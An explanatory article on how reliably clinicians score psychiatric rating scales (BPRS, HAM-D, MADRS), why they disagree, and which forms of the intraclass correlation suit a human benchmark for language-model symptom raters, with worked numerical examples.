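# Human Inter-Rater and Intra-Rater Reliability as the Standard for Automated Symptom Raters

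## Symptom rating scales and why raters disagree

Psychiatry has no blood test for depression or psychosis. To measure how ill a patient is, a clinician interviews the patient, scores the severity of each symptom on a list called a clinician-rated scale, and usually adds up the scores. Investigators in drug trials use the totals to choose patients and to judge whether a drug worked better than a placebo. However, two clinicians who rate the same patient often give different scores, and a clinician who rates the same recording twice may not give the same score both times.

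Software can now do this scoring too, using a transcript, a recording or a clinical note. In many recent studies, the automated rater is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) cites evaluations in which such models reached an agreement of about 0.75 with trained raters of psychosis interviews, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers often compare such figures with a human benchmark, the agreement that clinicians reach among themselves. Does roughly matching that benchmark show that the software is good enough?

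Some would say an automated rater need only be as reliable as human raters, because clinics and trials already rely on them. Others think this standard is too low, since it is easy to meet when clinicians disagree a great deal, and even clinicians who agree may be making the same mistake. Another option is to base the standard on how much error a particular use of the score can tolerate, regardless of how reliable clinicians are.

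### Three scales

The Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS) covers a wide range of symptoms, from hallucinations and suspiciousness to guilt, anxiety and self-neglect. Ventura, Lukoff and colleagues (1993), in *Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS)*, set out an expanded version with 24 items. Raters score each item from 1 (absent) to 7 (extremely severe), so totals range from 24 to 168. Every level above 1 has an anchor, a short description of what the patient must report or show to get that score. For example, daily hallucinations score 5, and hallucinations that persist throughout the day score 7. Many anchors can be met either by how often the symptom occurs or by how much it disrupts the patient's life, and the rater must use whichever gives the higher score.

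Max Hamilton published the Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D) in 1960, for patients in hospital. It became the standard scale in antidepressant trials, and *An analysis of correlations among four outcome scales employed in clinical trials* (Jiang and Ahmed, 2009) still called its 17-item version the "gold standard". In the version printed in the clinical guide *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS)* (2011), some items are scored from 0 to 4 and others from 0 to 2. Three items cover sleep and can add six points to the total, while loss of energy and bodily aches share a single item worth two. The total runs from 0 to 52, according to the Belgian health ministry. A score of 7 or less counts as normal or recovered, and trials usually admit only patients who score 20 or more. *Standardizing the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2001) points out that versions with 6 to 29 items also circulate,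 and that authors seldom make clear which one they used.

The *Montgomery and Asberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS)*, which Montgomery and Åsberg published in 1979, is shorter. They chose symptoms that change with antidepressant treatment and scored each of the ten items from 0 to 6, for a total between 0 and 60. Only the even numbers have anchors. On the item for reported sadness, 2 means low spirits that lift without difficulty and 4 means pervasive gloom, and the rater has to decide whether a 3 fits better for anything in between.

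### What patients report and what raters see

Some of these scores depend on what the patient says and others on what the rater observes. In the BPRS, items 1 to 14 are based on the patient's account, although elevated mood, bizarre behaviour and self-neglect also draw on observation. Items 15 to 24 are based on observed behaviour and speech. The same state can fall under two items. Worry that the patient describes is rated under anxiety, and visible fidgeting or hand-wringing is rated under tension. Montgomery and Åsberg likewise split sadness into one item for what the patient reports and another for what shows in face, speech and posture.

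The first item of the HAM-D, depressed mood, draws on both what the patient reports and what the rater observes. A patient who admits to low mood only when asked scores 1, one who mentions it unprompted scores 2, and one who shows it through face, posture, voice or tears scores 3. In *Multidimensional voiceprint feature assessment system for identifying the depression*, a study of children and adolescents, raters scored slowness, agitation and bodily anxiety from observation, depressed mood from both sources, and most other items from what the patient told them.

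A MADRS rating covers the past week, but the rater may see the patient for less than half an hour. Williams and Kobak (2008), in *Development and reliability of a structured interview guide*, therefore added a question to the item on apparent sadness, asking patients whether they think they have looked sad to other people. Even an item about appearance then rests partly on what the patient reports. Software that works from a transcript alone is more limited. It can look for disorganised speech, but it cannot detect a motionless face or constant pacing unless somebody mentions them.

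### Two clinicians and one patient

Anna, an invented patient, is a teacher who has been depressed for two months. Two clinicians, Dr Lee and Dr Moss, interview her separately on the same day and score her on the MADRS.

Raters who ask different questions can get different facts from the same patient. Dr Lee asks Anna whether she has had trouble falling asleep. She has not, so Dr Lee gives 0 for reduced sleep. Dr Moss asks how she has been sleeping, and Anna explains that she wakes at four every morning, more than two hours too early, so Dr Moss gives 4. Both clinicians scored what they heard correctly. *Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009), which examines 30 pairs of videotaped interviews, calls this problem information variance. The MADRS was especially prone to it because Montgomery and Åsberg published no questions to go with the items. Williams and Kobak wrote an interview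 guide that fixes the opening questions for each item and supplies follow-ups.

Anna also tells both raters that she can still read the newspaper but has to go over each paragraph twice. On the concentration item, 2 means occasional difficulty in collecting one's thoughts and 4 means difficulty that reduces the ability to read or hold a conversation. Dr Lee gives 4 because Anna's reading has suffered. Dr Moss gives 2 because he thinks most tired people read like that. Raters can disagree like this because they interpret the same remark differently (interpretation variance) or because they use different rules for turning it into a number (criterion variance). A clear rule settles some cases. For example, voices that persist all day but hardly disturb a patient's life fit the BPRS anchor for 7 by frequency and the anchor for 5 by interference. The manual requires a 7, but a rater who had never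 read that instruction might reasonably give a 6.

Whole professions can differ in this way. In *The Diagnostic Criteria of American and British Psychiatrists*, Kendell, Sharpe and colleagues (1971) showed psychiatrists in both countries the same videotaped interviews with eight patients. They found that the American concept of schizophrenia included part of what the British called depression and much of what they called mania, neurosis or personality disorder. According to *The psychiatric interview*, a structured interview and shared diagnostic criteria could remove most of this difference.

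Some raters also score consistently higher or lower than others. Suppose Dr Moss has spent years on a ward for the most severe depressions, and Anna looks fairly well by comparison. Ventura and colleagues tell raters to compare patients with healthy people living and working in the community, because raters who compare them with very ill patients they have seen before will score systematically too low. Scoring half a point too low on each of the ten MADRS items lowers the total by five points. This average difference between raters is called an offset. A constant offset leaves patients in the same order but still moves some of them across any fixed cut-off, such as the entry score for a trial.

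Raters also disagree because of lapses. Dr Lee looks down to write and misses how quickly Anna's smile fades. Dr Moss forgets a remark about Anna's appetite before filling in the form, or ticks the wrong box. Unlike an offset, these lapses shift scores in both directions and should roughly cancel over many patients, but they can still make Anna's score wrong.

Anna's symptoms may also change. If Dr Moss saw her a week later, she might have improved, and two different scores could both be right. Even on the same day, she may tell one interviewer something she kept from the other. Patients play down symptoms because they fear being committed to hospital or given a higher dose, and Ventura and colleagues warn that "Not really" is a different answer from "No". Their manual also describes a patient who talks freely to the interviewer, and so scores 3 for blunted affect, but who is withdrawn enough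 among other patients to score 5. The rater may blend the two, which is sensible but gives raters another way to differ.

### True score, error and reliability

Psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, reduces all this to one line:

$$X = T + E$$

Here $X$ is the observed score, $T$ the true score and $E$ the error. The true score is the average a patient would get over endlessly many equivalent ratings, and the error is the distance between one rating and that average. Errors therefore average zero. If they are also unrelated to the true scores, the variances (a measure of how widely scores spread across patients) simply add up, and reliability is the true part of the total:

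$$\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2 \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

Suppose the true MADRS totals in a group of patients have a variance of 80 and the rating errors have a variance of 20. Reliability is then 80/100, or 0.8. If the same raters make the same errors in a more similar group of patients, with a true variance of only 20, reliability is 0.5. Reliability therefore depends on the patients as well as the raters, and it can fall even if nobody rates less carefully. The intraclass correlation, which most studies of symptom scales report, estimates this ratio of true variance to total variance.

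The model also explains Hamilton's advice, repeated by the Belgian health ministry, that two examiners should rate the same interview independently and average their scores. If their errors are independent, averaging halves the error variance and raises reliability in the first group from 0.8 to 0.89.

Unreliable ratings make it harder for trials to detect a difference between drug and placebo, because rating error widens the spread of scores without changing the average difference. Williams and Kobak cite a calculation by Müller and Szegedi in which a fall in reliability from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the chance of detecting a real difference from 71% to 51%.

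What counts as error depends on which ratings are treated as equivalent. If they are all ratings by Dr Moss, then Dr Moss's habit of scoring low is part of Anna's true score, because every one of those ratings contains it, but if they are ratings by any trained clinician, the habit is error. A mistake that all clinicians make is part of the true score under either definition, so a "true" score can be wrong, and averaging ratings will not remove the mistake.

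Validity concerns whether the score is right. *Current Concepts in Validity and Reliability for Psychometric Instruments* (Cook and Beckman, 2006) defines it as how far a score can be interpreted as representing the underlying condition of interest. Suppose Anna slept fourteen hours a day and overate. Both can be symptoms of depression, but the HAM-D's sleep and appetite items cover only lost sleep and lost appetite. Clinicians could agree perfectly on a total that understates how ill she is. They could also agree on a score that is too low because she hid her thoughts of suicide from all of them.

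Researchers often check a scale's validity by comparing it with another scale for the same illness. Jiang and Ahmed pooled 22 trials of the antidepressant venlafaxine and found a correlation of 0.62 between the HAM-D and the MADRS before treatment, and of 0.92 between the changes in the two scores by week eight. The second correlation is impressively high, but it probably overstates the validity of both scales. They share several symptoms, and the same clinician generally scores both, so one mistaken impression of a patient can push both totals in the same direction.

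A score needs some reliability to be valid. In the true-score model, its correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.81 can correlate at most 0.9 with anything else. However, a perfectly reliable score can still have no validity.

Researchers estimate reliability in several ways, which differ in the sources of error they include. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters' scores distinguish among the same patients. For diagnoses, which have no scores, *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* defines it as the degree to which clinicians agree. If Dr Lee and Dr Moss each interview Anna, their scores can differ because they asked different questions or because she changed between interviews. Having both doctors score the same recording removes these two sources of disagreement.

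Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores from two separate interviews, and any real change in the patient between them lowers it. For this reason, Williams and Kobak held both interviews on the same day, separated by a distracting task of 5 to 15 minutes. A different clinician conducted each interview, so the study measured both test-retest and inter-rater reliability.

Intra-rater reliability is how closely one rater's scores for the same material agree on two occasions. Dr Moss's habit of scoring low does not reduce it, because the habit affects both sets of scores. A program's reliability is likewise not reduced if it misreads a transcript in the same way on every run. This is one reason Lin considers it easier to show that language models rate reliably than to show that their ratings are valid.

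## How the reliability of human raters is measured, and what it comes to

Published figures for how well clinicians agree on the HAM-D range from mediocre to nearly perfect. Prasad, Udupa and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-rater reliability of Hamilton depression rating scale using video-recorded interviews*, cite a review in which the intraclass correlation (ICC) between raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.99. Some of those raters were surely better than others, but investigators also measure agreement in different ways, and the method determines which kinds of disagreement can show up.

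### Two raters, one interview

The simplest method is to have both raters attend the same interview. Dr Lee interviews Anna while Dr Moss listens, and each fills in a form without consulting the other. Because they hear the same answers, they cannot disagree because of different questions or a change in Anna between interviews. All the other sources of disagreement remain. Dr Moss may also pick up hints about Dr Lee's scores. If she moves straight on after Anna's answer about appetite, he can guess that she will score it 0.

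*Bipolar Disorder Patients Follow-up (BDPF)* used this method with five psychiatry residents and 35 people with bipolar disorder. One resident asked the questions and all five scored independently. On a seven-item version of the HAM-D, the correlations between pairs of residents ran from 0.92 to 0.96. These were Pearson correlations, which ignore any constant difference between raters, so a resident who scored every patient three points higher than a colleague would still correlate perfectly with that colleague.

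A second rater can score a recorded interview later and elsewhere, without knowing whether the patient has had treatment. Prasad and colleagues filmed 18 HAM-D interviews in Bangalore, 13 before treatment and 5 after four weeks of it. They cut anything that revealed the treatment and gave the recordings to a resident with two years' experience in psychiatry. The ICC for the total score was 0.989, though they do not state which form of ICC they used. The patients' scores ranged from 1 to 26, which makes patients easy to tell apart, and the interviewers knew the recordings would be used in a reliability study. Prasad and colleagues warn that raters who interview the patient separately may differ more.

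Reliability has been lower with other recordings. In *Warwick-India-Canada (WIC) global mental health group*, research staff at two Indian sites scored recorded interviews with ten patients in a first episode of psychosis. Their ICCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across scales that included the BPRS and the MADRS.

Like this second rater, software that scores a transcript depends on questions that somebody else chose to ask. Human reliability measured from recordings is therefore a closer comparison for the software than reliability measured from separate interviews, although a rater watching a video can also see the patient's face.

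### Separate interviews

When clinicians interview the patient separately, every source of disagreement can affect their scores. *Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* gives a rough idea of how much each source contributes. Independent assessors reviewed 30 pairs of HAM-D interviews, with both interviews in a pair held on the same day, and coded the main reason for each discrepancy in the scores. They attributed 39% of the discrepancies to interpretation, 30% to different information, 27% to different scoring criteria and 4% to something that only one rater noticed or remembered. The 30% that came from different information could not have arisen if both raters had scored the same interview.

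*Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* also shows how much training matters. Experienced raters who had been through calibration, which means practising together until they score alike, reached an ICC of 0.93. Raters who had never used the HAM-D reached 0.77, and experienced raters without calibration reached only 0.55. Each figure is based on just ten patients, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Surprisingly, the novices did better than the uncalibrated experienced raters, perhaps because clinicians who use a scale for years without comparing notes develop firm scoring habits of their own.

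Separate interviews can still produce high reliability. In *Development and reliability of a structured interview guide*, 81 pairs of raters used the guide to interview patients separately, and their MADRS totals had an ICC of 0.93. All ten items had good to excellent reliability. The guide probably helped, because it reduces differences in the questions raters ask.

Hafkenscheid's two studies of the BPRS, from 1991 and 1993, also used separate interviews, and researchers have since used their figures as a benchmark for a language model. Concordance on the items was good, but few items remained acceptable after correction for chance. This can happen because many BPRS symptoms are absent in most patients. If two raters both score nearly everyone 1 for a symptom such as grandiosity, they will agree almost all the time, even if they disagree about which patients are grandiose.

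Agreement on diagnoses also suffers when a second interviewer conducts a new interview. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) reports on a meta-analysis of 46 studies with 8,146 participants. Diagnoses from repeated structured interviews had a kappa, which measures agreement on categories beyond chance, of 0.69. Results varied greatly between studies.

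When raters interview a patient separately and disagree, nobody can tell whether the raters erred or the patient changed. Bossio Botero, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, largely avoided this problem by replacing the patients with a language model that had a synthetic voice. They gave the model a fixed MADRS profile for each of four invented patients, with totals from 14 to 39. Five experienced clinicians then interviewed all four. The single-rater ICC for the total score was 0.90, with systematic differences between raters counted as error.

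The 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from 0.68 to 0.99, so the result is compatible with anything from fairly modest to near-perfect reliability. An ICC depends on differences between patients, and the twenty interviews covered only four patients. The raters also saw each patient's intended scores after submitting their own, so they could adjust before the next interview.

The clinicians agreed well with one another, but they missed the intended totals by 5.8 points on average, mostly by scoring too high. Bossio Botero and colleagues could not tell whether the model had exaggerated the symptoms or the clinicians had over-scored them.

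### Certification with training videos

Before a drug trial begins, raters often have to pass a test. They score a recorded interview and compare their scores with those that experts have agreed on. *Evaluating rater competency for CNS clinical trials* (2006) describes such an exercise with 1,241 raters at nine meetings of trial investigators. These tests typically use many raters and very few patients. They measure how closely each rater matches the experts rather than how well the raters agree with one another, so a rater who makes the same mistakes as the experts still passes.

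Kølbæk, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy and Reliability of Ratings*, tested 110 staff of Danish psychiatric hospitals, more than half of them nurses. The staff first scored a filmed HAM-D interview without instruction. Only 43% were accurate, defined as within one point of the experts on every item and within six points on the total. The staff then watched an hour-long introduction and scored five more interviews, each followed by a video in which experts explained the correct scores. On the last interview, after three days of training, 70% were accurate.

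The training helped most on the items that were hardest to rate. Chance-corrected agreement on the sexual interest item rose from 0.47 at the start of training to 0.84 at the end. Agreement on the early waking item was already 0.97 at the start, since patients can usually say when they woke up.

Two studies measured the reliability of the expanded Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS). In *Reliability of an Italian standardized and expanded Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale* (1999), 28 psychiatrists and psychologists, 54 medical students and 27 students of psychosocial rehabilitation trained on videotapes. All three groups reached high inter-rater reliability. In *Inter-rater reliability of the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale* (2003), Schützwohl, Jarosz-Nowak and colleagues gave experienced researchers at five European sites only a brief training session. Afterwards, the researchers usually agreed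 on whether a symptom was present, but their reliability was often poor for the severity of single symptoms. Reliability was good for the subscales, which combine several items.

The evidence that clinical experience makes raters more reliable is mixed. Kølbæk and colleagues found no link between years of experience and accuracy before training, and the Italian students did well. But *Interrater reliability of the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression*, a study of the Dutch HAM-D, found a kappa of 0.65 for all raters together and the highest kappas among the most experienced. The evidence for training in shared rules is more consistent than the evidence for experience alone. Readers therefore can't judge much about the quality of a human benchmark from the label "experienced clinicians" unless the study also reports how those clinicians trained.

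Scoring a video does not test whether a rater can conduct an interview. A rater can score a well-conducted recording perfectly and still fail to ask their own patient about suicide. *Rating the raters* (2006) examined a small sample of HAM-D interviews from two industry-sponsored drug trials and found that the raters' interviewing skills were below what many would consider acceptable.

### Checking scores during a trial

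Some trials keep checking their raters after certification. The site clinician records each interview, and a remote rater listens to the recording and scores it without knowing the clinician's score. Both raters score the same interview, as in the studies from Bangalore and elsewhere, but here the ratings come from ordinary trial work.

Targum and Catania (2019), in *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder*, analysed 3,736 pairs of MADRS scores from 397 site raters and 42 remote raters in five depression trials. Both worked for Bracket, a company that ran such rating checks under contract. The overall ICC was 0.947 (form not stated). In 6.7% of pairs, the totals differed by more than six points, usually because the site rater had not followed the scoring conventions or had kept the interview too short, in one case to three and a half minutes.

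Agreement was high even for the apparent sadness item (ICC 0.884), although the remote raters could not see the patient. Both raters may have relied mainly on what the patient said, so this agreement does not show that raters can judge how sad a patient looks without seeing them. The interview guides included the question about looking sad to other people, and scores for apparent and reported sadness were nearly interchangeable (ICC 0.876 between the two items).

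Sapko, Kolesar and colleagues (2024) report an even higher ICC, 0.984, in *Quality Assurance of Depression Ratings in Psychiatric Clinical Trials*. They compared 236 pairs of MADRS scores from 58 patients with bipolar depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers worked for NRx, the drug company that ran the trial. The site's total and the company rater's total differed by an average of 1.8 points.

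The company chose sites whose raters had at least five years' experience. Whenever two totals differed by four points or more, a company rater contacted the site to discuss the scores and retrained the site rater if necessary. The share of paired totals within three points of each other rose from 88% at the baseline visit to 100% at the last visit. Sapko and colleagues acknowledge that agreement would probably have been lower without this feedback. Their figure shows the agreement raters can reach with constant correction, which few clinics provide.

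Trial raters may also score too high because their site needs patients, and they can be tempted, perhaps unconsciously, to nudge a borderline case over the entry score. In Targum and Catania's trials, site raters scored about one point higher than remote raters at the screening visit, but not significantly higher later. Sapko and colleagues found that the site's score was higher in 39 of 58 pairs at baseline and lower in 13. But it was also higher twice as often as it was lower at the final visit, when patients no longer had to qualify, so a wish to enrol patients cannot be the whole explanation.

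### One rater on two occasions

Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one rater scores the same material. To measure it, Dr Moss scores a recording of Anna, waits, and scores it again. The recording doesn't change, so any difference between the scores comes from him. But if he does the second rating the next morning, he may remember giving a 4 for sleep and give it again, which would make his scores look more consistent than his judgement is. A longer gap helps, as does mixing Anna's recording with many others. Software that starts each run afresh has no memory of its earlier score, so comparing its consistency with that of people who remember theirs is misleading.

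Alternatively, Dr Moss could interview Anna again, which would test his questioning as well as his scoring. But this would measure test-retest reliability, which falls if Anna has changed between interviews, and she may also remember what she said last time.

Trajković and colleagues collected reliability figures for the HAM-D in *Reliability of the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression* (2011), a meta-analysis of studies from 1960 to 2008. Test-retest reliability ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 and generally fell as the interval between tests grew (correlation −0.74). The most likely reason is that the patients themselves changed, because depression can improve or worsen within weeks. A figure of 0.65 after a long interval is therefore weak evidence that raters are inconsistent. The meta-analysis has no separate category for raters who scored the same recording twice.

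Raters can also drift over months, gradually changing how they apply the scale. Suppose Dr Moss becomes more lenient during an eight-week trial. His patients will seem to improve even if they feel no better, whether they take the drug or the placebo. If Dr Lee becomes more lenient at the same pace, the two will still agree, so their inter-rater reliability won't reveal the drift. To detect shared drift, investigators need a fixed reference, such as recordings with agreed scores.

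Rothman, Yavorsky and colleagues (2011), in *Quantifying rater drift on the HAM-D*, had 167 raters score two videotaped interviews after online training and assessed them again 12 months later. The ICC fell only from 0.752 to 0.730, but concordance with the expert ratings fell from 99.3% to 87%. About one rating in eight was therefore out of line after a year, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at the start, though Rothman and colleagues call this fall slight. Only some of the raters drifted. Because the tapes showed only two patients, the ICCs are also weak evidence of how well these raters could tell patients apart.

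Rothman and colleagues worry that drift makes trials too small, because investigators choose the number of patients on the assumption that reliability will hold steady. Berendsen, Verdegaal and colleagues (2020), in *An old but still burning problem*, note that raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the number of patients a trial needs by roughly 40%. This fits a rule that the number needed is inversely proportional to reliability. By that rule, a fall from 0.752 to 0.730 would require only about 3% more patients.

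Some research groups regularly check their raters' reliability. *Training and Quality Assurance with the Brief Psychiatric Rating-Scale* (Ventura, 1993) describes a programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which trainees used a manual with detailed anchors while watching recorded BPRS interviews or conducting live ones. Trainees with and without advanced degrees reached high reliability and maintained it. In *EFFORT-D*, a trial of running therapy for depression, the outcome assessors met monthly to rate a patient from outside the trial on the HAM-D. If their totals differed by more than two points, the investigators scheduled more training.

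### Why the same scale gives 0.6 and 0.9

In the HAM-D meta-analysis, the average ICC between raters was 0.937, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.914 to 0.954. This average may overstate the reliability of clinicians in general, because only 409 of the 5,548 articles that Trajković and colleagues collected reported a reliability coefficient of any kind. Researchers who measure reliability probably train their raters more carefully than those who do not, and they may be more willing to publish a good result than a bad one.

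Antidepressant trials seldom report inter-rater reliability. Berendsen and colleagues searched 179 double-blind trials published between 2000 and January 2020 and found that eight (4.5%) reported an inter-rater coefficient and 27.9% reported rater training. A 2002 survey had found reliability figures in 19% of depression trials, so reporting seems to have worsened. Berendsen and colleagues assume that investigators would report reliability if they had measured it, but nine further trials mentioned assessing it and gave no number, which suggests that some investigators do not. Nobody outside most antidepressant trials can therefore say how reliable their ratings were, and the average of 0.937 may well be too high for them.

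Some published inter-rater figures may not measure agreement between raters. Carneiro, Fernandes and Moreno (2015), in *Hamilton depression rating scale and montgomery–asberg depression rating scale*, rated 91 Brazilian patients before treatment and after four and eight weeks. They report inter-rater ICCs of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.85 for the HAM-D and 0.84, 0.70 and 0.80 for the MADRS. However, they describe only one tester per patient. The six figures are also almost identical to their values for Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items of a scale vary together. One form of ICC, calculated across items instead of raters, equals alpha. Carneiro and colleagues may therefore have measured the internal consistency of the two scales, so their figures would be a risky human benchmark.

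Even when two studies measure the same thing, the choice of patients can change the result greatly. Targum and Catania's trials show this well because the same pool of raters used the same scale throughout. In the table below, the standard deviation measures how widely the site raters' scores spread around their average. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the random error in one score. It can be calculated from the published figures by multiplying the variance of the scores, averaged over site and remote raters, by one minus the ICC and taking the square root.

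| Visit | Pairs of scores | Standard deviation (points) | ICC | Standard error of measurement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 296 | 5.0 | 0.749 | 2.6 |
| Baseline | 1,108 | 6.1 | 0.833 | 2.5 |
| After the start of treatment | 2,049 | 11.2 | 0.952 | 2.4 |
| Final visit | 283 | 12.1 | 0.966 | 2.2 |

The ICC rose from fair at screening to excellent at the final visit mainly because the patients came to differ more from one another. The raters' typical error hardly changed. Trials admit only people above a certain score, so at screening everyone is ill to a similar degree. By the final visit some have recovered and others have not, and raters can easily tell them apart. If the raters' errors at the final visit had been as large as those at screening, the ICC would still have been about 0.95.

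Sapko and colleagues calculated their ICC of 0.984 by pooling all visits, so the same patient could appear once with a high score before treatment and again with a low score after it. Pooling widens the spread of scores, which raises the ICC even if no rater becomes more accurate.

Total scores usually look more reliable than single items because some rating errors cancel out in the sum. In Targum and Catania's data, the ICC was 0.947 for the total and ranged from 0.84 (lassitude) to 0.93 (suicidal thoughts) for the items. The five clinicians who interviewed the virtual patients reached 0.90 on the total but only 0.63 on inner tension and 0.69 on concentration, though these item figures are very rough because there were only four patients. A benchmark for the total score therefore cannot show whether a machine rates single symptoms as well as people do.

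How reliable raters appear also depends on which statistic a study reports. For the HAM-D, Trajković and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.81 and an average ICC of 0.937. A study that reports kappa may therefore seem to have worse raters than one that reports an ICC, even if the raters are equally good.

A human benchmark therefore depends on the study's design, its patients and its raters' training. Suppose a language model scores MADRS recordings from a screening visit and reaches an ICC of 0.80 with the site raters. The model looks clearly worse than a person when compared with the pooled 0.947 from Targum and Catania's trials, but slightly better when compared with the 0.749 that their remote raters reached at screening. The screening figure is the fairer comparison if the model's patients were about as similar to one another as the patients screened in those trials.

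## The intraclass correlation: its forms, formulas and cut-offs

Neither Prasad and colleagues nor Targum and Catania stated which form of ICC they used, and the choice can greatly change the result. In *Intraclass Correlations*, Shrout and Fleiss (1979) applied six forms to one small table of ratings, in which four judges each rated the same six targets, and got values from 0.17 to 0.91.

Many researchers don't report which form of the ICC they used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found that none of the studies that reported an ICC specified its form. This also leaves room for abuse, because researchers who want to defend a rating method could search for the most favorable coefficient, as Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark point out in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an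 Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*.

### From a table of scores to a ratio

Suppose several raters have scored the same patients. Put the scores in a table with one row for each patient and one column for each rater. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as a sum of four parts, which can be written as

$$x_{ij} = \mu + p_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

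Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $p_i$ is how far patient $i$'s true score lies from that average, $r_j$ is rater $j$'s offset, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. The remainder includes both lapses and reactions to particular patients, as when Dr Moss is stricter than usual with people who talk a lot. Separating the two requires each rater to score each patient more than once.

If the parts are unrelated, the variance of the scores is the sum of $\sigma_p^2$ for patients, $\sigma_r^2$ for raters and $\sigma_e^2$ for the remainder. An ICC is the patient variance divided by the sum of the patient variance and whatever variance counts as error. The forms differ mainly in whether $\sigma_r^2$, the variance of the raters' offsets, counts as error.

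These variances have to be estimated from the table, using four quantities called mean squares. With $n$ patients and $k$ raters, and with $\bar{x}_{i\cdot}$ for a patient's average, $\bar{x}_{\cdot j}$ for a rater's average and $\bar{x}$ for the average of all scores, they are

$$BMS = \frac{k}{n-1}\sum_i(\bar{x}_{i\cdot}-\bar{x})^2 \qquad JMS = \frac{n}{k-1}\sum_j(\bar{x}_{\cdot j}-\bar{x})^2$$

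$$WMS = \frac{1}{n(k-1)}\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_{i\cdot})^2 \qquad EMS = \frac{1}{(n-1)(k-1)}\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_{i\cdot}-\bar{x}_{\cdot j}+\bar{x})^2$$

BMS measures how much the patients' averages differ, and JMS how much the raters' (or judges') averages differ. WMS measures how much the scores for a single patient differ. EMS measures the disagreement left over after allowing for each rater's offset.

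Each mean square estimates a known mixture of the variances. EMS estimates $\sigma_e^2$ alone, and WMS estimates $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2$. A patient's average over $k$ raters varies with the true differences between patients and with the error that averaging has not removed, which gives $\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2/k$. BMS is $k$ times this, or $k\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2$. Offsets do not enter it, because every patient had the same raters. By the same reasoning, JMS estimates $n\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2$. Subtraction then gives the two variances that are still missing:

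$$\sigma_p^2 \approx \frac{BMS-EMS}{k} \qquad \sigma_r^2 \approx \frac{JMS-EMS}{n}$$

### Six formulas

Putting these estimates into the ratio gives Shrout and Fleiss's six forms. The first number in each form's name indicates the study design. The second is 1 for the reliability of one rater's score and $k$ for the reliability of the average of $k$ raters' scores.

| Form | One rater | Average of $k$ raters |
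|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,k) | $\dfrac{BMS-WMS}{BMS+(k-1)WMS}$ | $\dfrac{BMS-WMS}{BMS}$ |
| ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) | $\dfrac{BMS-EMS}{BMS+(k-1)EMS+\frac{k}{n}(JMS-EMS)}$ | $\dfrac{BMS-EMS}{BMS+\frac{1}{n}(JMS-EMS)}$ |
| ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) | $\dfrac{BMS-EMS}{BMS+(k-1)EMS}$ | $\dfrac{BMS-EMS}{BMS}$ |

ICC(1,1) is for studies in which a different set of raters scores each patient. A rater's tendency to score high or low then cannot be separated from other errors, so all disagreement counts as error. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives the example of a study at several distant centres, each with its own raters.

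ICC(2,1) is for studies in which the same raters score every patient and represent a larger pool of raters. It shows whether one rater could replace another, for example whether Anna would get the same score if Dr Moss took over from Dr Lee. Offsets between raters count as error, so this is an ICC of absolute agreement.

ICC(3,1) is an ICC of consistency because it excludes offsets between raters. It measures whether the raters find the same differences between patients, even if one of them always scores higher. Shrout and Fleiss meant it for studies whose raters are the only ones of interest. Its average-rater version, ICC(3,k), equals Cronbach's alpha.

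*Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) uses other names, ICC(A,1) for agreement and ICC(C,1) for consistency, and many recent papers follow it. It distinguishes ten forms, because either kind can apply to raters who represent a larger pool or to raters who do not. That distinction mostly affects how the result is interpreted. The ten forms need only six different calculations, according to the manual for the *icc* command in the statistics program Stata.

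### A machine that scores four points lower

Suppose a clinician gives five patients total scores of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26, and a machine scores each of them four points lower, at 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22. The patients' averages are 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and the overall average is 16. The mean squares are:

- BMS = 2 × (64 + 16 + 0 + 16 + 64) / 4 = 80
- JMS = 5 × (4 + 4) / 1 = 40
- WMS = 5 × (4 + 4) / 5 = 8
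- EMS = 0, because the offset explains all the disagreement

The three single-rater ICCs follow from these:

$$ICC(3,1) = \frac{80}{80} = 1.00 \qquad ICC(2,1) = \frac{80}{80+\frac{2}{5}\times 40} = 0.83 \qquad ICC(1,1) = \frac{80-8}{80+8} = 0.82$$

If a trial admits patients who score 20 or more, two of the five would qualify on the clinician's scores but only one on the machine's, even though the machine is perfectly consistent with the clinician and its agreement looks good.

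ICC(1,1) is the wrong form here because the same two raters scored everyone. Liljequist and colleagues show that in such a study it estimates neither agreement nor consistency correctly. They still suggest calculating all three single-rater forms. If the three values are nearly equal, the raters have no important offset. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, the offset is important, and researchers should report both consistency and agreement.

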